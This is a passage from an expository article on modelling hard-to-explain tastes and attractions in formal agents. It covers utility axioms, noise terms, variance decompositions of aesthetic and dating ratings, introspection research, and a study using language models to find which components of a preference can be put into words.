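# Representing tastes, attractions and other hard-to-explain preferences in formal agents

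## What a non-rational preference is, and what a formal agent needs

A *non-rational preference* is one that its holder does not base on reasons. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, for example, can usually say that she likes the taste more, but can't explain any further. The same goes for a favourite song, or for a face that one person finds beautiful and another finds plain. Unlike "irrational", the term "non-rational" does not imply that the person has made a mistake.

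Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, describes what a person wants with a ranking of options or a utility function, which gives each option a number. Economists, psychologists and statisticians who work from records of actual choices usually add a random term to that number, because people do not choose the same way every time. A formal agent, in this setting, is little more than a set of options, a ranking or utility function, and a rule for choosing. It is not obvious whether a taste nobody can explain can be described this way, or how much of that taste the random term can adequately represent.

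### Three properties that people run together

"She can't say why she likes it" might mean that she has no reason, that she has one but can't put it into words, or that her likes are inconsistent with one another. Each of these conditions occurs without the others.

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* that he hated the feel of velvet, the sound of buzzing house-flies and the effect of most overhead lights (quoted in Taliaferro 2012). He could easily put these dislikes into words, and they involve no contradiction, but they are not based on any reason.

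An *inconsistent preference* breaks one of the consistency axioms described below. The best-known kind is a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* retells Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other balls are equally attractive to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue. She can give a reason for each preference, but she has no favorite box. The cycle is possible because she doesn't notice some of the differences between the balls. She likes the red ball in box 1 more than the one in box 2, yet finds each of them as attractive as the red ball in box 3.

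A *tacit preference* guides choice although its holder cannot fully put it into words. For example, a greengrocer might pick melons by tapping them. He has a good reason, since he wants the riper one, and he chooses consistently, but he cannot describe the sound he goes by.

Tastes in faces and music are probably often both reasonless and tacit, which may be why people confuse the two properties. The difference matters when building a model, because asking people will not reveal a preference they can't put into words. An inconsistent preference may have no utility function that represents it. Lacking reasons does not by itself cause either problem.

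### What a utility function requires

Write x ≽ y for "this person finds x at least as good as y". She strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not; she is indifferent, x ∼ y, when both hold. Two axioms do most of the work:

- Completeness: for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

A function u *represents* the preference if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preference is complete and transitive. One such function sets u(x) to the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. If someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to cocoa, coffee gets 3, tea 2 and cocoa 1. Because the preference is transitive, coffee is at least as good as every option that tea is at least as good as. Coffee's count also includes coffee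 itself, which tea's does not, so it is higher.

Only the order of these numbers matters. Any strictly increasing transformation of them represents the same preference, so 900, 2 and −5 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1. Economists call such a utility function *ordinal*. Under an ordinal function, it is meaningless to say that she likes coffee twice as much as tea, or that she prefers coffee to tea more strongly than she prefers tea to cocoa.

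Both axioms are open to dispute. People may leave a pair unranked without regarding the two options as equally good, which makes the preference *incomplete*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case against transitivity involving 1,000 cups of coffee, with no sugar in the first, one grain in the second, and so on up to 999 grains. A drinker who takes her coffee black cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next. Transitivity then requires her to be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she is not. This conflict arises because she cannot taste such small differences, regardless of whether she has reasons for liking coffee black.

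The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. A dealer trades her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, which leaves her with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument works only if she finds every swap worth some money no matter how many she has already made, and a real collector would presumably catch on. It shows why a circular preference is awkward to act on, but perhaps little more.

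Ranking gambles requires further axioms. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood names independence and monotonicity alongside transitivity. Independence means that someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers "coffee if the coin lands heads, cocoa if tails" to "tea if heads, cocoa if tails", since the cocoa is common to both. Monotonicity means that if she would rather bet on rain than on no rain to get her preferred drink, she must bet the same way with any other pair of prizes. Together with "structure" axioms, which require a complete ranking of an infinite stock of gambles, these axioms imply that she ranks gambles by their expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. The utility function is then unique up to the choice of a unit and a zero point, like a temperature scale, so gaps between utilities can be compared.

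Suppose the coffee drinker is indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of coffee and a 40% chance of cocoa. If coffee has a utility of 1 and cocoa has a utility of 0, then tea has a utility of 0.6. This gives her taste a precise utility function without requiring her to explain why she likes coffee.

The axioms restrict how preferences fit together but don't require a reason for any of them, so a taste held for no reason can satisfy them as well as any other preference. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, write that the theory is usually read as treating reason as an instrument for one's ends, whatever those ends are.

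The ornament circle disappears if "box 1 when the alternative was box 2" and "box 1 when the alternative was box 3" count as different options. The philosopher John Broome uses this point against moderate Humeans, who hold that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent. He argues that if any difference can distinguish two options, consistency rules out nothing. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humean, but its defence relies on standard decision theory's assumption that the description of the problem already captures everything relevant to the agent. The theory offers no test of whether that description is legitimate. This is a burden when modelling tastes, because the modeller has to decide whether "coffee" is one option or several (morning coffee, coffee in company) before any axiom applies.

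### Whether a taste needs reasons

On the Humean view, named after David Hume, every reason for acting depends on some desire, and basic desires have no reasons behind them and don't need any. Hume's example is a man who exercises because he wants to be healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason.

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, rejects that view. He holds that reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting, and that a desire can therefore be irrational in itself. His example is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference, who cares about his own future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. The man has no false beliefs, and his preferences can be complete and transitive, so a utility function could represent them. If Parfit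 is right to call these preferences irrational, they are irrational in a way that the axioms do not rule out.

Yet even Parfit argues that likings and dislikings of one's own present sensations cannot be rational or irrational. When some people like a sensation that others hate, he says, neither group is making a mistake about value. He classes these likings and dislikings as "non-rational desires", together with thirst and hunger. So the two camps agree that the coffee drinker's liking is neither rational nor irrational, but disagree about its role in giving her reasons. In a draft of *On What Matters* quoted in Sobel's *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Parfit adds that she has no reason to like the taste, but that her liking it gives her a reason to seek it out. Sobel replies that a Humean can accept all of this by treating a liking as a desire, and an unusually well-informed one, since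 its object is a taste the person is having at that moment. He had complained earlier, in *Pain for Objectivists*, that views like Parfit's cannot account persuasively for reasons of mere taste, such as reasons to seek out particular flavours or smells.

A modeller can leave most of this unsettled, but one detail matters for a formal agent. Parfit insists that people can like or dislike only sensations they are now having, whereas they choose a drink before tasting it. Their choices are therefore direct evidence of what they expect to like, and only indirect evidence of what they do like.

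Wedgwood raises a more serious objection. He identifies three mental states that the Humean could mean by "preference" and concludes that none of them saves the theory.

If preferences are likings, they can conflict. He might like a man's company for the wit and dislike it for the callousness, so that he likes A more than B in one way and B more than A in another. This is not irrational, but it gives no single ranking. If preferences are choices, they shift with the *menu*, the set of options on offer. Offered a career in the army or a career in the church, a reasonable person may regard both as eligible. If the same army career with $500 more in salary is added to the menu, the plain army career is no longer eligible, but the church still is. The person now ranks the church above the plain army career, which they did not do before, and no fixed pair of utilities gives both results. Finally,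 preferences might be judgments that one option is better than another. These would satisfy the axioms if "better" meant a higher expectation of goodness, but then goodness would guide the choice and utility would be unnecessary. He concludes that a utility function cannot measure preferences as the Humean conceives them.

The point about mixed likings looks weaker when applied to a taste for coffee than to friendships. Wedgwood thinks an all-things-considered liking must come from reasoning, which would make it a choice or a judgment. That is plausible for a long book or a difficult friend, but people sip two coffees and like one better overall without adding up bitterness and aroma. Sobel offers a way to define this overall comparison. A person likes one experience more than another if she has had both, remembers them accurately, and prefers that one for how it feels. This lets her compare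 any two sensations she has had, but it does not guarantee that her preferences will be transitive.

The menu problem is harder to dismiss, and whether it arises for drinks or songs is an empirical question. Wedgwood also wants a theory of what ideally rational people ought to choose. He grants that a looser notion, on which people merely behave as if they had a utility function, may serve economists who want tractable and roughly correct predictions. That notion may be enough for forecasting orders in a café, but the objection is more serious for someone who wants to know what the customer enjoys.

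### The analyst and the noise term

In everyday English, saying that a woman prefers coffee describes a tendency, and she may still order tea on some mornings. Wedgwood calls this tendency a preference-disposition, a generalisation over many occasions, and sets it aside because it is unlikely to meet the strict requirements of the axioms. Someone modelling tastes, though, usually wants to capture that tendency.

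Call whoever models her from outside the *analyst*. The analyst sees what she orders and only part of what moves her. Suppose the record (invented again) covers 100 mornings, with 73 coffees and 27 teas. A single fixed ranking with coffee on top predicts 100 coffees and fails 27 times. The standard repair is to split the value of each option in two:

U(x) = v(x) + e(x)

Here v(x) is the *systematic utility*, which stays the same from one morning to the next, and e(x) is the *noise term*, which the model draws afresh each time. She takes coffee over tea whenever U(coffee) is the larger, that is, whenever e(tea) − e(coffee) is less than v(coffee) − v(tea). The choice rate then depends on the distribution of the noise. If the two draws are independent and come from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, their difference follows a logistic curve, and the result is the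 *Bradley-Terry model*, or logit:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(x) − v(y)) / s))

The number s is the scale of the noise. With a utility difference of 1 and a scale of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, which matches the café record. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Unlike in the ordinal case, the size of the gaps between utilities is now meaningful. Once s is fixed, the choice rates determine every difference in v, and only the zero point remains free. But the analyst sets the scale by convention. A difference of 2 at scale 2 also gives 73%, so we cannot tell from the record whether a taste is strong with a lot of noise or mild with little.

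The noise term also handles the thousand cups of coffee, while keeping the systematic utilities transitive. Suppose each grain of sugar lowers the drinker's systematic utility by 0.01 units, another invented figure, and the noise scale is 1. Between neighbouring cups she picks the less sweet one 50.2% of the time, which looks like indifference. Between the first cup and the last, she picks the unsweetened one more than 99.99% of the time.

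The formula doesn't explain why she ordered the 27 teas. Perhaps she drinks tea when she has a cold, or a colleague sometimes uses her card, or she pressed the wrong button. A *structured model* would explain some of those mornings with a named or learned variable, such as her health, whereas the Bradley-Terry model has only the noise term e(x). Both models can reproduce the 73% figure, so we can't tell from that figure alone which causes the noise term stands for.

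## Measuring how much of a liking is stable

The café record followed one woman choosing between the same two drinks. In most data on taste, many people each rate many songs, faces or pictures, usually once. Their ratings differ a great deal, and an analyst who puts every unexplained difference into the noise term may lose a lot of real taste. The first check is to have the same people rate the same items again.

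### Splitting a rating into four parts

Suppose person i rates option j in round k. Statisticians write the rating as a sum:

rating(i, j, k) = average + option(j) + rater(i) + private(i, j) + residual(i, j, k)

The option effect is how far an option's average rating across all raters is above or below the overall average, and its variance measures *shared taste*. The rater effect is how generously a person rates the options in general. *Private taste* is the stable part of a person's liking for a particular option that those two effects don't explain. The residual is whatever changes from one round of ratings to the next.

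Suppose the average rating is 4 on a scale of 1 to 7, a song scores 1 point above average across all listeners, and Ann rates everything half a point low. The analyst expects her to give the song 4.5, but she gives it 7. She might have added the extra 2.5 points because she loves the song or because she heard it on a good day. The analyst can't tell which from one rating, because private taste and the residual each have one value for each pair of person and song. Adding a point to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the rating unchanged.

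A second round of ratings helps separate private taste from the residual, because private taste carries over and we assume the residual doesn't. If Ann gives the song 7 again, she probably loves it. Across all pairs of people and songs, the covariance between the two rounds' leftovers estimates the variance of private taste. Half the variance of the changes between rounds estimates the variance of the residual.

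If the four parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance, so each part accounts for a share of it. In an invented example, the option effect accounts for 0.25, the rater effect for 0.15, private taste for 0.35 and the residual for 0.25. With a single round of ratings, an analyst can identify the option and rater effects, but the remaining 0.60 looks like noise. If the round is repeated, the analyst can split that 0.60 into 0.35 for private taste and 0.25 for the residual.

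The rater effect is harder to interpret, because Ann may enjoy music less than other people do or may just give lower marks. This ambiguity doesn't affect a formal agent's choice among songs, since the rater effect lowers the value of every song equally. It would matter if the agent were choosing between music and silence.

### The ceiling on prediction

A model that uses only the identity of the person and the option cannot predict the residual, because the residual changes between rounds while those inputs stay the same. In the invented example, the best such model therefore explains 75% of the variance in a new round, and a model built from people's averages and songs' averages explains 40%. Explaining more than 75% would require information about what changed between rounds, such as Ann's mood.

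Researchers more often report correlations. The rater effect is constant within one person's ratings and drops out, so Ann's two rounds correlate at 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. Two different people share only the option effect, so their ratings correlate at 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29. Correlations for real judgments of faces are similar. Williams and Garrido (2025) put typical agreement between two people at about 0.3 to 0.4, and one person's agreement with herself on a retest at about 0.7.

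The retest correlation is the maximum *share of variance* a model can explain, so the highest correlation a model can reach is its square root. Both of Ann's rounds contain noise, but a perfect prediction contains none, so it would correlate with a single round at the square root of 0.71, which is 0.84. A model's predictions can therefore correlate with a person's judgments more strongly than those judgments correlate with each other. This happened in *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026), where 1,682 people arranged faces on a screen so that faces with similar personalities were close together. Two halves of one person's arrangements correlated at 0.309, while a model's predictions correlated with that person's held-out arrangements at 0.338. The model was still below the maximum correlation of about 0.56.

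Averages over many raters can also make taste look more widely shared than it is, because personal tastes and day-to-day variation cancel out. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (2019) reports beauty ratings of photographs in which the averages from two halves of the sample correlated at 0.98, while ratings from a typical pair of individuals correlated at 0.40. With the invented shares above, the averages of two groups of 50 people would correlate at about 0.95, although shared taste makes up only a quarter of the variance. In follow-up ratings with repeats, summarised in *Brain's geometries for movements and beauty judgments* (2025), shared taste accounted for 19% of the variance in beauty ratings and personal taste for 58%.

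Low agreement between people is just as ambiguous without a retest. *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (2025) found strong agreement between countries about shapes (a correlation of 0.84) but much less about how liking varies with hue (0.46). People within a country generally disagreed about the same kinds of stimuli as countries did. The group data are consistent with either noisier judgments of those stimuli or more varied individual tastes.

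### Faces, objects, paintings and landscapes

An online experiment with 124 participants separates the two explanations. Each participant rated 50 images for beauty on a seven-point scale, then rated them all again in the same session. One group saw faces, another saw novel three-dimensional objects, and a third saw grids of randomly coloured squares.

| Images | Correlation of one person's two rounds | Correlation between two people |
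|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Novel objects | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Random colour patterns | 0.07 | 0.00 |

People agreed with each other about as much on the objects as on the colour patterns. Only the second round shows that they had definite tastes in the objects, which differed from person to person, and almost none in the patterns. A noise term therefore loses almost nothing for the patterns but would discard nearly everything worth modelling for the objects. People agreed very closely on how dangerous the objects looked, so the objects were not inherently hard to agree about.

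Based on simulations, the same researchers recommend at least 60 raters and 30 options for such a study as a rule of thumb. Two rounds of rating can be too few. When 44 students rated faces or objects ten times, the estimated shared portion of stable taste in faces ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on which two rounds were used. The estimates settled down after about six rounds. If all the rounds take place in one session, people may also remember their earlier answers, which would make their taste look steadier than it is.

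An experiment in Vienna left a week between rounds. Its 95 participants, all women and mostly psychology students, rated 100 abstract paintings for liking and 100 male faces for attractiveness. Half of them went by their own taste, and their ratings split as follows. (Small effects of the session make up the rest.)

| Share of variance | Abstract paintings | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Option effect (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
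| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater effect | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Residual | 22.6% | 18.2% |

With only one round of ratings, 69% of the variance in the painting ratings would have been unexplained, and about two-thirds of that is private taste. The residuals for paintings and faces are fairly close, so the women were only a little less steady about abstract art than about faces, and the main difference is that they disagreed more with one another about the art.

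The other half of the women were asked to guess what people in general would like. Even then, the "private" component was 38% for paintings and 19% for faces. The decomposition therefore isolates any stable personal view of an option, including a stable opinion about other people's taste. It measures liking only when participants are asked what they themselves like.

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared a wider range of images. One way to score agreement is to correlate each person's ratings with the average of everybody else's. According to the figures in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, this correlation was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.39 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. In a second experiment, the same people rated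 both landscapes and the outsides of buildings. They agreed more about the landscapes, although their own ratings were equally reliable for both, so careless rating does not explain the greater disagreement over buildings. *Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, describes a different task, in which people pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen. Shared taste was again strongest for faces, followed by landscapes, and there was little for architecture or art.

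### The shares depend on the question and the options

These percentages depend partly on which options are compared. Almost everyone prefers fresh coffee to yesterday's cold dregs, so including the dregs in a tasting raises the share of variance that the option effect explains. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, found that a more diverse set of faces increased the shared part of judgments. According to Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, the faces in Vessel's comparison were ethnically diverse, which may be one reason why agreement about them was so high.

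How much of a judgment is shared also depends on what people are asked to judge. Albohn and colleagues found more shared than private variance in judgments of directly visible traits such as masculinity, but more private than shared variance in judgments of trustworthiness. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, had people rate faces twice and treated each person's retest correlation as the upper bound on their agreement with others. Agreement on the gender of unfamiliar faces (0.79) was close to its bound (0.87), while agreement on dominance (0.37) was well below its bound (0.62).

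The answer format also changes the result. An earlier version of the Albohn paper (2023) reports that yes-or-no answers produced more shared variance than answers on a scale with several points. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (2026), people answered questions about their values in life twice within minutes. When they ranked the whole list, the two orders agreed at 0.47 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. When they picked only the best and worst items from a set, agreement rose to 0.69. The second task spared them from ordering the middle of the list, where rankings changed most, and presumably did not make their values firmer. Some of what looks like unstable preference is therefore noise from the method of asking.

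Another problem is that tastes can actually change between rounds. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, had 76 people aged 3 to 99 rank sets of eight pictures twice, two weeks apart. Random shuffling would move each picture by 2.6 places on average. Children aged 3 to 6 moved them by 2.1 places and undergraduates, the steadiest group, by 1.1. A move of one place might only mean that two pictures were nearly tied, but it could also be a small change of mind, which the decomposition would include in the residual.

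### Finding private taste without asking twice

Researchers can also show that a leftover contains taste without having people repeat their ratings. If the leftover in someone's ratings of some faces helps to predict the leftover in her ratings of others, it cannot all be noise. Higashi applied this idea to ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. In one of them, 2,501 people rated the attractiveness of 102 faces, and 47% of the variance remained after Higashi subtracted each person's average and each face's average. The main patterns of disagreement in one half of the raters closely matched those in the other half, which independent noise would not produce.

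Higashi's model describes each picture by its position on a few shared dimensions and each person by the weights she gives those dimensions. It estimates the weights from a small number of her ratings and then predicts the rest. For faces, the population average alone had a correlation of 0.590 with a person's remaining ratings, and the model raised this to 0.622 using 20 of her ratings. The gain was much larger for artworks, where using 100 ratings raised the correlation from 0.432 to 0.575, or from roughly 19% of the variance explained to 33%.

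Raters' private tastes in the artworks differed mainly in how much they liked figurative art compared with abstract art. The model's weights for this preference formed a single spread-out cluster. For 28% of raters, the preference ran in the opposite direction from the population average, so the average would mispredict which way they lean.

The modest gain for faces sets only a lower limit on private taste. Someone who likes one particular face because it resembles her brother's has a stable liking that only a retest would reveal, since no weighting of shared dimensions would capture it. The gain also varies with who is rating. Higashi analysed *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset in which 129 students in Japan and China each rated art, fashion and landscapes. Personal weights improved predictions for art about a quarter as much as in the other sample, although both samples rated artworks from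 the same collection.

### Attraction between two people

Dating researchers use the same decomposition under different names. *Actor variance* corresponds to the rater effect and reflects how much a person tends to desire everyone she meets. *Partner variance* corresponds to the option effect and reflects how much everyone tends to desire a given person. *Relationship variance* corresponds to private taste and reflects one person's particular desire for another, beyond those two tendencies. A matchmaking service needs to predict this last part.

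Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tried to predict all three. Two samples of students, 163 and 187 people, filled in a questionnaire on more than 100 traits and preferences, including personality, values and the qualities they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, each student went on about twelve four-minute speed dates with members of the opposite sex. After each date, they rated three statements about how much they liked the partner, how sexually attracted they were and whether they were likely to say yes to another meeting.

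Relationship variance, the part particular to the pair, made up the largest share of desire at 31–36%. Partner variance made up 23–26% and actor variance 12–14%, with 27–32% left as error. Random forests, a machine-learning method that averages thousands of decision trees and can detect combinations of traits that weren't specified in advance, predicted 4–18% of actor variance and 7–27% of partner variance, but only about −5% to 1% of relationship variance. A negative figure means that the model did worse than guessing the same average for every couple.

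The method seems to have been adequate, since the random forests found combinations of two people's traits in simulated data where desire did depend on them. When Joel and colleagues gave the forests the students' impressions from just after each date, the forests predicted 16–29% of relationship variance, and a feeling of chemistry was the best predictor. The chemistry result is weaker evidence than it might seem, because "we had chemistry" and "I was attracted to him" are nearly the same answer, given within the same two minutes.

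For *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* (2023), Eastwick, Joel and colleagues followed 208 single first-year students for seven months. Every three weeks, the students named the two people they were most interested in and rated everyone they had named so far, 1,065 potential partners in all. The students' own traits predicted about 7% of the variance in their initial and peak interest. Their views of the particular partner predicted about 31%, and adding the traits raised this by only about 3 percentage points, which was not a significant improvement. This was a weaker test of compatibility than the speed dates because the potential partners filled in no questionnaires.

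In the follow-up, interest at the start only weakly predicted interest at the last report, with a standardised coefficient of 0.26, and none of the models could predict who would gain or lose interest. An earlier study that Pugach and colleagues cite found a retest correlation of 0.74 for ratings of facial attractiveness a week apart. Comparing the two makes attraction look somewhat less stable than it should, because months passed instead of a week and the students named people when they were especially interested in them. Ratings that start high have little room to differ and are likely to fall, and average interest did drop by nearly a full point out of seven within three weeks.

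### Whether an unpredictable liking is a random one

Joel and colleagues could not predict attraction to a particular person in two samples of speed daters, despite using many established measures and a flexible method. This gives some support to the view that such attraction is random, but does not prove it. They compare attraction to an earthquake, which has causes but cannot be forecast. They also allow that nobody may have measured the right traits yet, or that desire may depend on many tiny interactions, which would take many thousands of daters to detect.

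Tastes in faces show why the inference fails. Chicago Booth, reporting on work by Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, describes people's private preferences about faces as hard to change and impossible to predict from simple demographics such as race or gender. Albohn and colleagues did find that age was the best predictor of the private part, but the best predictor can still be weak. In Higashi's data, the personal weights from 40 face ratings predicted well whether someone preferred male or female faces. The same weights identified which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, a person belonged to only 33% of the time, against 25% for guessing. An analyst trying to predict these tastes from a demographic questionnaire, without any ratings, might well have treated them entirely as noise.

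Still, nobody has shown that the relationship part of a speed date is as stable as private taste in faces. Each pair met once, so the only repetition was across three questions answered in one sitting. The 31–36% may reflect a lasting attraction to that person, but it could equally reflect a brief reaction to something like a good joke. Asking the students again the next morning would separate a passing mood from an impression that lasts overnight. Ratings after a second date would be harder to interpret, because a change might be a response to what the two people had since learned about each other.

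One could also use Higashi's approach and predict a dater's reactions to her next six partners from her reactions to the first six. Joel and colleagues predicted desire only from questionnaires and from impressions of the date itself. For a matchmaker who has only those questionnaires, a noise term predicts who will particularly like whom about as well as anything Joel and colleagues tried. But it would be a mistake to represent the daters as having no preferences of their own among the people they met.

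## Measuring how much of a liking can be put into words

A retest can show that Ann's love of a song is stable, but not what she loves about it. If somebody can describe what she loves, a modeller can write it as a criterion, such as "slow, with a low voice", and score new songs against it. Otherwise, the modeller has to train a model on examples of songs she likes.

### Explaining a taste can change it

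Asking people why they like something is the obvious way to find their criteria, but it may also change their ratings. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students rate strawberry jams that experts had already rated. The students who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than the students who didn't. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, drawing on a popular book by Jonah Lehrer, reports a correlation of 0.55 with the experts for students who only tasted and rated the jams. In a teaching version by the psychologists Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, the experimenter discards the written reasons, and a colleague who doesn't know which group a taster is in collects the ratings. This should reduce any pressure on tasters to stay consistent with what they wrote.

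Wilson and Schooler found the same effect when 243 students chose college courses, with earlier student evaluations as the expert opinion. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that disagreeing with experts about jam is hardly a mistake, and they used people's own later satisfaction as the test instead.

In one experiment, researchers showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two captioned photographs of cats. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest answered questions about their degree and career plans. After rating the posters, each woman was left alone in the room to choose one to take home. The Monet or the Van Gogh was chosen by 20 of the 21 women who gave no reasons (95%), compared with 14 of the 22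 who gave reasons (64%).

An experimenter phoned the women an average of about 25 days later. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, scoring about 0.5 lower on an index of standardised answers to questions such as whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it. Wilson and colleagues think that explaining a taste draws attention to features that are easy to name, and that people later return to their usual way of judging. The written reasons fit this account. The women who gave them listed about twice as many good points as bad ones for the humorous posters, which the other group mostly disliked. What each woman wrote also correlated closely with her later ratings, at 0.93 on average.

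Women who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than women in the other group who took one. This result fits less well, because giving reasons had apparently not steered the less satisfied women towards a cat. These groups had only 14 and 19 women, so the difference could be due to chance.

The effect was clearest among women who had taken few art courses. Wilson and colleagues also doubt that it would occur with a can opener, since the few plausible reasons for liking one are probably the real ones. They cite earlier evidence that attending to a feeling, without trying to explain it, does not disrupt it in this way. An analyst who wants both a rating and the reasons for it should therefore ask for the rating first.

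### People can explain choices they didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly gave participants the other picture and asked why they had chosen it. *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), by the same research group, explains that a second card, showing the opposite face, was hidden behind the visible one. Participants often failed to notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected.

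The British Psychological Society's Research Digest reports that these explanations were as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of real choices. Johansson told the Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out that participants had noticed the swap but were afraid to mention it.

The group later repeated the experiment with jam and tea, secretly switching the contents of the sample containers after participants had chosen. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even with very different pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half.

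A fluent, confident explanation is poor evidence that a modeller has found the right criterion. This doesn't mean people are usually wrong about their real choices, because the method exposes a false explanation only when the experimenter has swapped the option. *People confabulate with high confidence* could reconcile these points by proposing that people invent explanations when a decision rests on weak internal evidence. Someone who barely preferred one face to the other may have little to remember about why.

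### People can often weigh features from a list

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights they estimated from the choices.

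Across the nine attributes, a participant's reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 on average. In a second study, which generated new pairs of homes for each participant, the correlation was 0.86. In a third, in which people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they picked, it was 0.57. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

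About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants might also have inferred their weights from their own choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants therefore knew something about their choices that the choices alone did not reveal, whether from introspection or from having known themselves longer.

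Farber (2026), in a student thesis on food choice, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Only 12.9% of the 471 participants gave the top rank to the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices. But each person made only 27 choices among foods with nine attributes. Simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that they needed about 100 choices to estimate one person's attribute weights accurately, so poor estimates may explain some of Farber's mismatches.

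The poster and home experiments also tested different abilities. The women with the posters had to think of the relevant features themselves, whereas the participants choosing homes were given a list and only had to say how much each item mattered. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that features may be harder to report when nobody lists them. With a good list, a modeller can often learn the weights by asking people. A face or a song doesn't come with such a list, and the person who likes it may not be able to write one.

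### Searching for the list by machine

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, used language models to search for the list. Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments come from real decisions, such as a conference accepting a paper, a jury awarding a prize or readers voting for a joke, rather than from ratings requested for the study. Most come from totals of votes and other engagement, and about 16 million are individually recorded.

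The dataset supports 42 prediction tasks. In each, the aim is to tell texts that people favoured from texts they did not, and the researchers compared three kinds of model:

- **Programs** check features that code can measure, such as whether a software change passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs.
- **Stated criteria** include the programs and add criteria written in words. A language model reads each text and scores it on each criterion. Two of the criteria for stories were "no stumbles read aloud" and "micro-tension keeps pages turning".
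- **The full model** is a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgments. In one version it also receives the scores on the stated criteria, and the researchers report whichever version does better.

The *articulability gap* is how much better the full model predicts preferences than the stated criteria do. Spangher and colleagues measure how well each predicts by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen one that was not favoured. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

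Their clearest case is story upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a forum where one user posts a premise and others write stories based on it. Programs had an AUC of 0.609, stated criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. In 1,000 pairs of a favoured and an unfavoured story, the criteria would order about 665 correctly and the full model about 792. Guessing would get 500 right, so the criteria gain 165 pairs over chance and the full model gains 292. The criteria therefore achieve 57% of the full model's gain. The other 43% is the articulability gap as a share of the preference that the full model can predict.

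The accuracy of that figure depends on both models. The gap would be too large if the search had missed useful criteria, or if the full model had learned something other than taste.

### Estimating what the search missed

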